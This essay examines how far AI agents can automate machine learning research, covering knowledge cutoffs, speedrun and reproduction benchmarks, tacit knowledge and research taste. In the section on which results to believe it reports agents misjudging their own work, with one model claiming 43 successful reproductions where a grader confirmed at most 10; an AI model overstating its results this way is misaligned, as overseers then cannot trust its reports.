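A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to some date, called the knowledge cutoff. Months of training and testing follow before release, and people keep using the model for months after that. OpenAI gives September 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, so the model's knowledge was about ten months out of date at release. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini was more than a year out of date when it was released.

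In 2022, Mario Krenn and colleagues estimated that the monthly number of AI papers was doubling about every 23 months. If that growth is steady, about a quarter of all AI papers ever written are less than ten months old. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, accepted 403 papers in 2015. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) started from a collection of 3,414 papers from the 2025 conference, which would take most of a year to read at ten a day. The collection included only papers with a public preprint.

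The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of how much recent papers help. It is a public contest to train a model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, sorted the records by where the main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from a paper or library contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas adapted from earlier work a factor of 3.0, and original ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. Most of the speedup therefore came from knowing what other people had published. Original ideas became more common later, and accounted for a third of the records after the first twenty.

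An agent with web search can find a paper posted this morning, and current models can take in the whole paper and its code at once. This solves the problem of access, provided the agent searches. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine learning paper with little human help, using models from 2025. Trehan and Chopra told the coding agent to search for the newest version of a library for the card game Hanabi, but it skipped the search and installed a standard older version. Even after they supplied current documentation, the agent often responded to errors by going back to the versions in its training data.

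### From a description to working code

Implementing a new training method correctly may be harder for a language model than getting access to it, because the code it writes leans toward what it has seen most often. A new method usually looks like a common one with a few lines changed. For instance, Muon averages gradients before orthogonalizing them, while an earlier method orthogonalized them first. An agent that uses the more familiar order by mistake will produce a program that runs without errors but tests the wrong idea.

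Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known account of this in October 2025, after spending a bit more than a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small chatbot. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that agents had been "not net useful" for it. A post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) shows that the agents were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They did well on boilerplate, and models also helped him rewrite one component in Rust, a language he was new to, because he had a working Python version to test against. But the agents kept misreading the core of the program as ordinary code.

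Karpathy's example concerns training on eight chips at once. Each chip computes gradients from its own share of the text, and the chips have to combine them before the weights change. Most people wrap the model in a standard PyTorch container that does this automatically, but Karpathy had written his own routine and put it inside the optimizer. The models kept trying to add the container anyway, although his routine already did the same job. They also used outdated functions and added defensive checks that he didn't want. Patel asked why they struggled even with techniques described in published papers. Karpathy answered that the models had learned the technique, but not how to fit it to the assumptions of a particular codebase.

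Tianyu Hua and colleagues measured this skill in ResearchCodeBench (2025). They took 20 recent machine learning papers, removed passages of code that implemented each paper's new idea, and asked models to fill the 212 gaps using the paper and the surrounding code. Tests checked whether the code behaved correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 37.3%, followed by OpenAI's o3 at 32.3%.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, built a test from the NanoGPT speedrun itself. Each of its 19 tasks gives an agent the training program behind one record and asks for a program as fast as the next record. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

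(t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025 with five ways of organizing the search, in 6,840 runs. Some agents got no hints, while others got pseudocode, a plain-language description, a short mock paper about the change, or a combination of these. The score measures how much of the improvement from the old record to the new one the agent recovered. If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent's program takes 9, the agent has recovered half of the improvement. The score is negative if the agent makes the program slower.

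Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode and at best 46% with all three hints. Pseudocode describes the change, so the agent only has to make it work in an existing program. Missing ideas therefore cannot explain most of the shortfall. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried the complicated change and introduced bugs.

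One task tested whether supplying new knowledge directly would help. The twelfth record came from switching to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that appeared in August 2024, and METR puts the human gain at 30%. Zhao and colleagues suspected the tool was too new for the models, so they gave the agents a post that explained it with examples. With the post, the share of the human speedup that R1 recovered fell from 9% to 7%, and o3-mini's share fell from 10% to 6%.

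o3-mini also fell further behind with each record when it had to build on its own previous program. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program instead, it recovered about 60% of the second. Real research builds on earlier changes, so this is probably the most worrying result for anyone who wanted to hand the work to the models of early 2025.

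### How newer models do

These models are now old, and Karpathy soon changed his mind. In early 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" and basically had worked since (quoted in Willison, 2026). By March, he said he had not written a line of code in months (Ma, 2026). In Karpathy's autoresearch project, agents change nanochat's training program, run it for five minutes and keep the changes that lower the loss. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that three teams of agents working on the same task found seven improvements, including changes to the initial values of the weight matrices and to the final learning rate.

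So within months, agents were improving a codebase that their predecessors could hardly read. This may be partly because nanochat had become public. Later models could have trained on it and on the discussion around it, so its unusual code may have been familiar to them. The same problem affects ResearchCodeBench and *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025), a similar test with 100 tasks from language-processing papers published in 2024, a year chosen to keep the answers out of the models' training data. A new model that did well on either test today might have seen the code in training.

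The speedrun itself offers a way round this, because a model cannot remember a record that has not been set. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect let Claude Code and Codex work for two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that after about 10,000 training runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* extended the test to 18 models, and Claude Fable 5 needed only 2,726 steps. In these later runs Prime Intellect blocked all internet access, so the agents had only their training, the files they were given and the results of their own experiments. Being months out of date evidently did not stop them. They could try thousands of variants of a small program and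 use the loss to find out when a remembered habit was wrong.

Recent knowledge was still useful. Bakouch (2026) recounts in *the era of (auto) research* that, shortly before the May results came out, the team noticed its agents no longer held the record. The team consulted the newer human records before restarting the agents for a third round.

Reproducing whole papers is a broader test. In CORE-Bench, an older benchmark, agents rerun released code that is known to work. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* now lists it as solved, after a run with Claude Opus 4.5. *RECLAIM* is harder because it uses papers in whatever state their authors left them. For each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one central result in advance and gave the agent a fixed budget of chip time to reproduce it.

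| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent trains the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent writes the method from the paper | 15% |

The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so these rates are a poor guide to how well the strongest agents would do. All four tested models are also newer than the papers, and their training data may include the released code, which would inflate the rates in the upper two rows.

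The agents' failed attempts used on average only 29% of their chip budget. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method compared the rebuilt part with a reported figure before using computation on it. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from poor working habits rather than missing knowledge, and developers can probably train better habits more easily than they can keep a model up to date.

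### Secret methods

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Some developers, especially in China, publish much more. Still, the large laboratories take in outside ideas more freely than they release their own. Developers of large models adopted Muon, which came from the open speedrun, but outsiders don't know how many comparable methods companies have kept private.

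Secrecy, however, is a weak argument against automation, because it holds back outsiders whether they are humans or machines. Even a talented researcher at a university doesn't know a company's private methods, while the company's own agents can read its code, internal reports and experiment records. If secret methods are a large part of the frontier, automated research will be weaker outside the leading laboratories but may do very well inside them.

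A company can also train a model on this material. The most valuable part may be the records of failure, and a large laboratory has logs of thousands of runs in which the obvious approach failed. METR points out that the speedrun's history shows only the ideas that worked. Published papers have the same bias, and it affects how models reason. Trehan and Chopra cite two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro on open problems and found it too confident in existing methods. This did not surprise them, because mathematicians seldom write down why the obvious approach fails.

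Training on these logs would give a model something close to the memory of a long-serving employee. The model would still lack rival companies' secrets and anything the staff know but have never put into words. Its knowledge of the company's code would also become outdated as the code changed after training. A company also has some reason to keep its secrets out of any model it sells, because a customer might extract them.

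### Local facts and the use of notes

Local knowledge can be public. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the record fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025. Anyone could read the code, but at the time many of the improvements appeared nowhere else. Some local knowledge is about the machines. In *RECLAIM*, one model failed on several papers because some software packages had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors. A stronger model had the same problem and, on one paper, built the missing package from source.

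Models won't learn facts like these in training, but new employees don't know them when they arrive either. Both have to read the code and run it. Reading is no longer much of an obstacle for a codebase of nanochat's size. In 2025 Karpathy could already paste all of it into GPT-5 Pro and get answers that were often "not too bad". Agents can also discover local facts that humans have missed. METR describes an agent system called Station, which found that compiled code in the speedrun was ignoring one of the program's settings, a problem the contestants had overlooked for months.

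Agents have trouble retaining what they find. An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and each new session starts without the previous one's experience. Trehan and Chopra saw their coding agent invent settings instead of using the ones in the plan, and later misremember functions it had written. They gave it a fixed settings file and had it write a log at the end of every session. This helped, but the logs eventually grew long enough to be a problem too. Other systems use similar methods. Willison, for example, mentions a 2026 plugin for autoresearch that stores the state of the work in a file.

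Notes let an agent keep what it would otherwise forget, but they are only as reliable as the conclusions in them. Suppose an agent tests a new normalization layer, makes a mistake in one line of code, and records that the idea failed. In every later session, the agent will read that note and avoid the idea. A human team can make the same error, but someone may remember that the test was rushed.

### The burden of knowledge

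The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that a field becomes harder to advance as it grows. He reasons that people are born knowing nothing and absorb information at a limited rate, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to study longer before it can add anything, or else specialize more narrowly and rely on teams.

Jones tested this on American patents and the ages of about 55,000 inventors. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields. In his model, these trends mean that each innovator contributes less, so an economy needs more and more innovators to keep growing at the same rate.

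The mechanism depends on human limits, so a growing field need not become harder for machines in the same way. People can't transfer knowledge from one head to another, so everyone has to learn it from the beginning. A developer can train a model once on far more text than any person could read and then run thousands of copies of it. In Jones's example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the microprocessor's architecture but needed Federico Faggin, perhaps the only person who could turn it into a working chip. A system with both kinds of expertise would not have needed to find him. If the burden of knowledge is heavy in machine learning, it slows human researchers and makes automation more attractive.

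But a model can read about a subject without mastering it. Jones's inventors study until they can contribute, whereas o3-mini recovered less than half of a speedup even when given the pseudocode. Karpathy suspects that models remember too much. He thinks they rely on what they have read, do badly on problems that depart from it, and might reason better with some of that knowledge removed. Later results suggest that this weakness has shrunk, at least where an agent can test its guesses quickly.

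Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, expect AI tools to help scientists absorb and prioritize new papers, but they expect human judgement to remain indispensable at some stages of research. The second expectation is close to an assumption of their model, which treats judgement as the ability that will be hardest for machines to match over the next ten years or so. They do not rule out that AI will eventually have it.

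### Which results to believe

The main difficulty for an AI system that can read everything is deciding what to believe. Many published results don't hold up when someone else tries them. Salunkhe and colleagues cite Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162. Having the code doesn't fully solve this problem, since the released files for seven of the papers in *RECLAIM* gave a different setting from the one in the text. Search makes it harder in one respect to decide what to believe, because it brings in more claims without identifying which are sound.

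An experienced researcher deals with this partly by knowing which groups do careful comparisons and which kinds of improvement tend to vanish. An AI system could try to replace that judgement by testing every paper. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed an average of about 26 hours of H100 time per attempt, so one attempt at each of the 3,414 papers in their collection would take about 87,000 hours, or roughly $175,000 at their price of $2 an hour. They chose cheap experiments, so the real cost would be higher, but a large laboratory could still afford it. The laboratory would learn which results hold in each paper's original setup, but not which of them still help when added to its own methods in a much larger model.

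The agents would also have to judge their own results correctly, and the ones in *RECLAIM* often did not. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successful reproductions, but the automated grader confirmed at most 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, undercounted its successes, claiming 19 when the grader found 27. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide which results to trust.

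## The case from tacit research judgement

Researchers decide which results to trust partly by a feel for the work, which they acquire over years and cannot fully explain. This tacit knowledge matters for automation because a model could read every paper and line of code and still miss what nobody wrote down. Cosmos Institute's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* uses this to explain why models that had read most of the scientific literature had made no groundbreaking discoveries. That explanation looks weaker after the Riemann proof, at least for mathematics, but machine learning researchers have no equivalent of the mathematicians' proof checker.

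### Polanyi's bicycle and Collins's laser

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that he could ride a bicycle but could not explain how he kept his balance. His 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is that a person can pick out a face among a million others without being able to say how.

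Polanyi explained this by the way attention works. People can describe what they attend to, but often not the details they rely on while attending to something else. Someone who recognizes a friend relies on the spacing of the eyes and the line of the jaw, but stops seeing the face as a whole when concentrating on either. A researcher who glances at a loss curve and says the learning rate is too high may be relying on the slope and jitter of the line in the same way.

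This is a good argument against building an expert machine by programming in the rules that experts give, but a much weaker one against machines that learn from examples, which is largely how people learn these skills too. Programs trained on labelled photographs now recognize faces well without being given rules for doing so.

The best-known evidence about tacit knowledge in science comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved from a laboratory where people already knew how to build one. Another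 British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

Such delays can be long. Western scientists did not manage to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire until 1999, 20 years after the Russians had made them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) blames missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the delay.

But not everything the laser builders lacked was tacit knowledge. Some scientists held information back. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Other facts were unknown even to the people with working lasers. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the device worked, and the inductance of a transformer, which everyone had thought insignificant, turned out to be crucial.

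Expert advice could also mislead. A source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossibly difficult. But another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

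A model that has only read papers is much like the laboratories that failed to build the laser. An agent that can run thousands of small experiments is better placed, because it can discover for itself practical details that the papers leave out. Collins accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything about it. Much of a training method is also code, which, unlike a laser, anyone with access can copy exactly. But copying the code doesn't pass on the judgement that led someone to write it that way.

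Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants that recent AI has brought "startling improvements in language handling" but remains sceptical. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, compare how language models gather data with how people build scientific knowledge. They argue that scientists learn which papers to take seriously through conversations in small, closed groups of experts, which language models cannot currently join.

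Collins and Thorne also gave a panel of models and a panel of people a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between doors on a game show, and got very different answers from the two panels. They describe a related fault called overshadowing, in which a familiar answer is so dominant that models keep giving it after a small change to the question has made it nonsensical. The agents that kept adding a standard PyTorch container to Karpathy's unusual program made a similar mistake. Collins and Thorne expect models to catch up on the new puzzle once people have discussed it, and conclude that the intelligence belongs to the people.

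Philosophers disagree about whether a model can have tacit knowledge. On a definition by the philosopher Martin Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of something, roughly, if one internal structure stands for it and systematically produces the behaviour that depends on it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that a model can meet this definition. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) notes that Davies himself denied that neural networks could.

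For automation, whether the system makes good decisions matters more than whether what it has counts as knowledge. The closed conversations that Collins and Thorne describe are partly a problem of access. An AI company could record its meetings and give its agents the transcripts. It can also test a method itself instead of asking what experts think of the paper that describes it.

### What research taste consists of

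Research taste covers several abilities, and some look much easier to automate than others.

Choosing a problem may be the hardest research judgement. An interviewee in Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), called it "such high leverage" because a dull topic makes a dull project however well the team carries it out. Even experts sometimes choose badly. People told the inventors of the TEA laser that the principle could not work, and a journal rejected their first paper because the referee didn't find it particularly interesting. In machine learning, researchers also have to guess what will matter at model sizes they have not tried. Another of Owen's interviewees said that some new training methods work on large models but had never worked on small ones, so a sensible programme of small tests would have discarded them.

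Deciding whether a small gain is real is closer to ordinary statistics. Suppose that repeated runs of one program end with losses that have a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new method seems to lower the loss by 0.005. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

0.01 × √(2/n)

For the gain to be twice its standard error, n has to be 32, which means 64 runs. If each run trains a billion-parameter model for three and a half days on one chip, testing one minor improvement takes about 220 chip-days. Even at that standard, a team that tests forty worthless changes should expect about one to pass by luck.

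Few teams would do this for every idea. Most look for other signs, such as whether the gain appears at several model sizes and whether there is a reason to expect it. An AI system can do the statistics well, but deciding how much evidence is worth gathering for an idea takes judgement.

Knowing when to stop is also different, because people who stop rarely find out whether they were right to. The laser's inventors persisted against expert advice and succeeded. The group whose copy failed may have stopped one adjustment short of success, or it may have avoided wasting a year.

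The remaining ability is working out why a run went badly, which takes up much of a researcher's week.

### A disappointing run

S. Zayd Enam argues in *Why is machine learning 'hard'?* that machine learning is difficult mainly because it is difficult to debug. The fault in an ordinary program is usually in the algorithm or the code, but in machine learning it can also be in the model or the data. If each of these four can be in five states and only one state is right, just one of the 5⁴ = 625 combinations works. Only 16 of the others have a single fault, and the researcher does not know at the start whether there is just one.

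In the normalization change described earlier, a researcher stops subtracting the mean and only divides by the root mean square. Suppose a billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.82 with the old formula, and small runs suggest that it will reach 2.80 with the new one. After three and a half days, the run with the new formula ends at 2.87. There are at least six possible explanations for the higher loss.

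| Possible cause | What the researcher would expect to see | A first check |
|---|---|---|
| Badly shuffled data | The loss jumps up at regular intervals | Look at the curve |
| Learning rate too high for this size | Spikes in the loss and unusually large gradients | Short runs at half the rate |
| A mistake in the code | An ordinary-looking curve that is too high from early on | Compare the layer's output with a hand calculation |
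| Numbers drifting in one direction | The average of the lists grows as the gap opens | Measure the averages in saved copies of the model |
| Chance | Repeat runs that differ by as much as 0.05 | Repeat the whole run |
| A gain that vanishes with size | No fault anywhere | Runs at several sizes |

The researcher starts with the loss curve, which takes no effort to look at. Enam describes a loss that fell but kept jumping back up, and it took him much trial and error to learn that this often means badly shuffled data. Someone who has seen the pattern before recognizes it in seconds. This curve has no jumps. The new run keeps level with the old one for the first third of its length, then falls steadily behind. That makes a simple coding mistake less likely, because it would probably have done harm from the start.

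The researcher loads a saved copy of the model from the point where the gap opened and finds that the lists in three layers have drifted far from an average of zero. The old formula would have removed this drift. To confirm the cause, the researcher restarts training from the saved copy with the subtraction restored in those three layers, and the gap begins to close. The idea may still be useful in the other layers.

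A hasty researcher or agent would have concluded that the method does not work at scale. This explanation is tempting because it fits almost any bad result. It also has no distinctive sign, so one can safely accept it only after ruling out the other explanations.

Little of this is tacit in the strict sense. The table fits on half a page, and current models have been trained on many like it. A researcher on the project would also have a sense of how likely each cause is in this codebase, perhaps because a colleague rewrote the data loader last week. Some of that knowledge is never published. One of Owen's interviewees said that much of their work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would not mention. Another had to reverse-engineer chip designs to write faster code for them.

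### Where judgement could come from

The most serious version of the argument from tacit knowledge concerns training signals. People and machines acquire judgement by making decisions and seeing how they turn out, and in research the results arrive slowly. Enam says it usually takes tens of hours or days to see the effect of a fix, and a whole project takes months. A researcher who finishes three projects a year will have seen sixty outcomes after twenty years. Each outcome costs money, and many are misleading because of chance or an undiscovered bug. Other people's results only partly make up for this, because researchers seldom publish failed experiments.

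The usual reply is that machines have already learned tacit skills without anyone spelling out how they work. Strong Go players often cannot say why a move feels right. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play, trained on 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, and then won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Easy feedback can't fully explain how this was possible. The rules of Go have always made exact scoring easy, yet Go programs remained weak for decades, until programmers had neural networks that could learn from the scores. But AlphaGo Zero also needed millions of clear results, and research can supply that many only with small models. At the speed assumed earlier, a 30-million-parameter run takes about four and a half minutes on one chip, so 1,000 chips could finish 4.9 million runs in about two weeks. With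 billion-parameter models, the same number of runs would take those chips 47 years.

A company could therefore train a system's judgement on small experiments almost as intensively as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on Go, but that judgement might not carry over to large experiments. This problem did not arise for AlphaGo Zero because it trained on the same game it was built to play.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much feedback a research system needs, though. Human researchers become good after dozens of projects, not millions. They learn from supervisors, from watching runs every day and from general reasoning. Language models also start with much knowledge from their training text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go.

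The argument is also stronger for some abilities than for others. Debugging has a fairly good training signal, because a fix either works or doesn't, and developers can create practice problems by planting faults in working programs. A system can learn to judge small gains by predicting the results of larger comparisons, although each of these takes a lot of compute. The signal is poor for choosing problems and deciding when to abandon them, because the value of a research direction may take years to show and nobody runs the projects that a team decided against. If tacit judgement holds back automation for long, it will most likely be in these choices. Researchers have begun to measure directly how well models choose experiments, which is better evidence than analogies with Go.

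### What eight researchers expected in 2024

The eight researchers whom Owen interviewed in 2024 made a similar distinction, describing planning as quick and engineering as slow. They said this in one-hour interviews, and Owen did not measure how they spent their hours. One estimated that debugging, broadly defined, took about 70% of their coding time.

All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two were very optimistic and expected agents to write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only modest effects, and one of them called a 20% to 50% productivity improvement optimistic.

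They were also more pessimistic about some obstacles than others. Four people worried about reliability, and two of them expected large improvements within five years. The numbers were the same for open-ended planning. Two people raised deep reasoning and two raised novelty, and none of them expected large improvements in either.

The interviewees seem to have been right that coding would be automated first and, in most cases, too cautious about the speed. By May 2026, Prime Intellect's speedrun agents were close to what the two optimists had expected by 2029, although on a very small model and with the goal fixed in advance. The agents also chose which changes to try, so implementation and hypotheses have proved less separate than the interviewees thought. Researchers still mostly decide which results to believe.

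One interviewee told Owen they doubted that having agents write the code would help much, even if the agents did it well. They said that in new work, writing the code yourself makes you notice every decision, and you need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong. If so, researchers who delegate all the code may slowly lose the judgement they were supposed to contribute. The same reasoning suggests that an agent writing the code is well placed to acquire that judgement, provided it can remember what it learned.

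### Agency and long projects

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that people overestimate how much of a researcher's job is abstract reasoning, meaning purely verbal, logical or mathematical work, including coding. They argue that most research tasks also need agency, the ability to work with images and equipment, and coherence over long projects. They expect that by the time AI systems have all of these abilities, AI will be able to do most other jobs too, so it will not automate science before everything else.

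Their main example is the medical scientist. They took 14 of the occupation's tasks from O*NET, a survey of American occupations. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of the 14, and for only one of the five most important. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether each task needed only reasoning, complex use of a computer, or physical presence, and found a similar pattern.

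This is weak evidence about machine learning. The most important task on the medical scientist's list is handling toxic materials safely, and others involve tissue samples and spectrometers, whereas a machine learning researcher does nearly everything on a computer. Critics add that AI research suits an unreliable worker better than surgery does, because a few excellent ideas can make up for many bad ones. It also has little regulation and very high salaries, and the companies building the systems know the work well and own detailed records of it. These are all reasons for them to automate their own research early.

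The point about long projects still holds. In machine learning, a researcher may have to keep a question in mind for months, remember why the team rejected an approach in March, and notice in June that the reason no longer applies. Answering many short problems correctly does not amount to this. Prime Intellect's agents worked for two weeks, but they could always measure their progress against a target loss. Tests that give agents a whole unpublished research question come closer to what Erdil and Barnett have in mind.

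## The case that automation is near

People who expect AI to automate algorithmic progress within a few years doubt that the work needs as much mathematics, recent knowledge and judgement as researchers think. They argue that many large advances were simple, that the loss gives an AI system a clear target, and that much of the remaining work is programming. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI strengthened the case with internal figures and a comparison with recent progress in mathematics.

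### How simple the advances were

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thinks AI systems could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and that millions of copies could then make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year. He argues from the simplicity of past advances, calling some of the biggest breakthroughs of the past decade "straightforward and hacky".

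One is the residual connection, which changes a layer's output from f(x) to f(x) + x. The usual explanation for its success is that it keeps the gradient from vanishing as it passes back through the layers. In a toy network where x is a single number and each f has a slope of 0.01, fifty layers multiply the gradient by 10^−100, making it too small to learn from. Adding x raises each slope to 1.01, so fifty layers multiply the gradient by about 1.64.

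Another is normalization, the rescaling of each layer's numbers that RMSNorm simplifies. Researchers still don't fully understand its effects. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues write in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* that layer normalization is very good at keeping a network able to learn when its task changes, for reasons that "remain mysterious".

The third is the correction of a scaling law. In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, with about the same training computation. Aschenbrenner describes the correction as fixing an implementation bug. Part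 of the problem was that the 2020 study had used the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of different lengths.

Gated activations are not on his list but may be the best example. Each transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which multiplies a list x by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the first step with the product of two separate multiplications:

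(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Here ⊗ multiplies matching entries, and Swish(z) is z times a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. Each number in xW therefore determines how much the matching number in xV is scaled. Because this version has three matrices instead of two, Shazeer narrowed the block from 3,072 to 2,048 units to keep the parameters and computation equal. The loss fell from 1.677 to 1.636, and to 1.633 with a slightly different function in place of Swish. Across repeated shorter runs of the standard version, the loss had a standard deviation of only 0.005.

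Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood. If a researcher can make a lasting improvement to the transformer without knowing why it works, an AI system shouldn't need to know either.

### Choosing among simple ideas

These examples are a biased sample because they include only ideas that worked. Researchers often propose simple changes, and most of them fail. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented dozens of published changes to the transformer and compared them with a standard model of 223 million parameters. Of the 51 variants in their results, only 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the standard model. Five of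 those 15 were gated activations, and several others had many more parameters or ran much more slowly.

Fedus and colleagues checked whether their tests had been unfair to the techniques that performed poorly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Because they had used the same training settings for every variant, they also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the original configuration, and the better of these still had a higher loss than the standard model (2.265 against 2.182). They concluded that many changes probably help only in the code and on the tasks for which their inventors developed them.

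These ideas had already passed their inventors' tests, so the success rate among untested ideas is presumably much lower. There are also many untested ideas. If a layer has ten places to make a change and ten simple changes are possible at each, there are 100 single changes, 4,500 pairs and 120,000 sets of three.

Whether this matters depends on the cost of a test. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 simple ideas, of which five are good. That hit rate is invented, but the costs follow from the chip speed and the price of $2 an hour used earlier. Testing one idea with thirty runs of a 30-million-parameter model costs about $4.50, so testing all of them costs $4,500. If four of the good ideas pass, along with 5% of the bad ones by luck, the system has 54 candidates, 50 of them bad. Testing each of these with ten runs of a billion-parameter model would add about $90,000. If this second round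 picks out the four good ideas, each has cost about $24,000, much less than a researcher's salary.

Now suppose the good ideas show no advantage below ten billion parameters. The small tests are then useless, and ten runs at the larger size cost about $167,000 per idea, or $167 million for the whole list. Someone who could cut the list to the 100 most promising ideas without losing a good one would save $150 million.

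So the argument from simplicity works well for ideas whose benefits show up in small models. For other ideas, the system needs either a huge amount of computation or good judgement about what to test. The Chinchilla conclusion, for example, can be stated in one sentence, but the DeepMind team trained more than 400 models to establish it.

Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to acquire the judgement too. He describes a senior researcher at a leading laboratory who kept turning down an intern's suggested experiments because years of trying things out had made the results predictable. Aschenbrenner thinks that a model trained to predict the results of millions of experiments could become better at it than any human. He may be right, but the simplicity of past ideas does little to support the claim that models can learn research taste this well.

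He also reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, which he considers perhaps the most compelling he has heard. Tens of thousands of academics already do machine learning research. If more research effort would speed up progress so much, they should be contributing more to the leading laboratories' progress than they do. They may not be because simple ideas are already plentiful and academics lack the computation to test which ones work in large models.

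### A target that a machine can measure

Aschenbrenner thinks AI research will be easier to automate than most science because it happens entirely on computers, whereas biology may need laboratory work and human subjects. He describes an AI researcher's job as reading papers, thinking of ideas, testing them in code, interpreting the results and repeating the process.

The loss makes this cycle look even more suitable for automation. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, summarizes the argument: better models have a lower loss, clever ideas can lower it, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. Barak doesn't think racing round this loop would be wise, but he evidently thinks it could work.

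A measurable target helps more when it is easy to measure. Wei observes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that some tasks are much quicker to check than to do. A team may need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can soon tell whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as long as adding them. Training methods are only partly easy to check. Reading the loss takes a second, but the model must be trained first. An AI system can therefore check its ideas with almost no human labour, but it still needs computation to do so.

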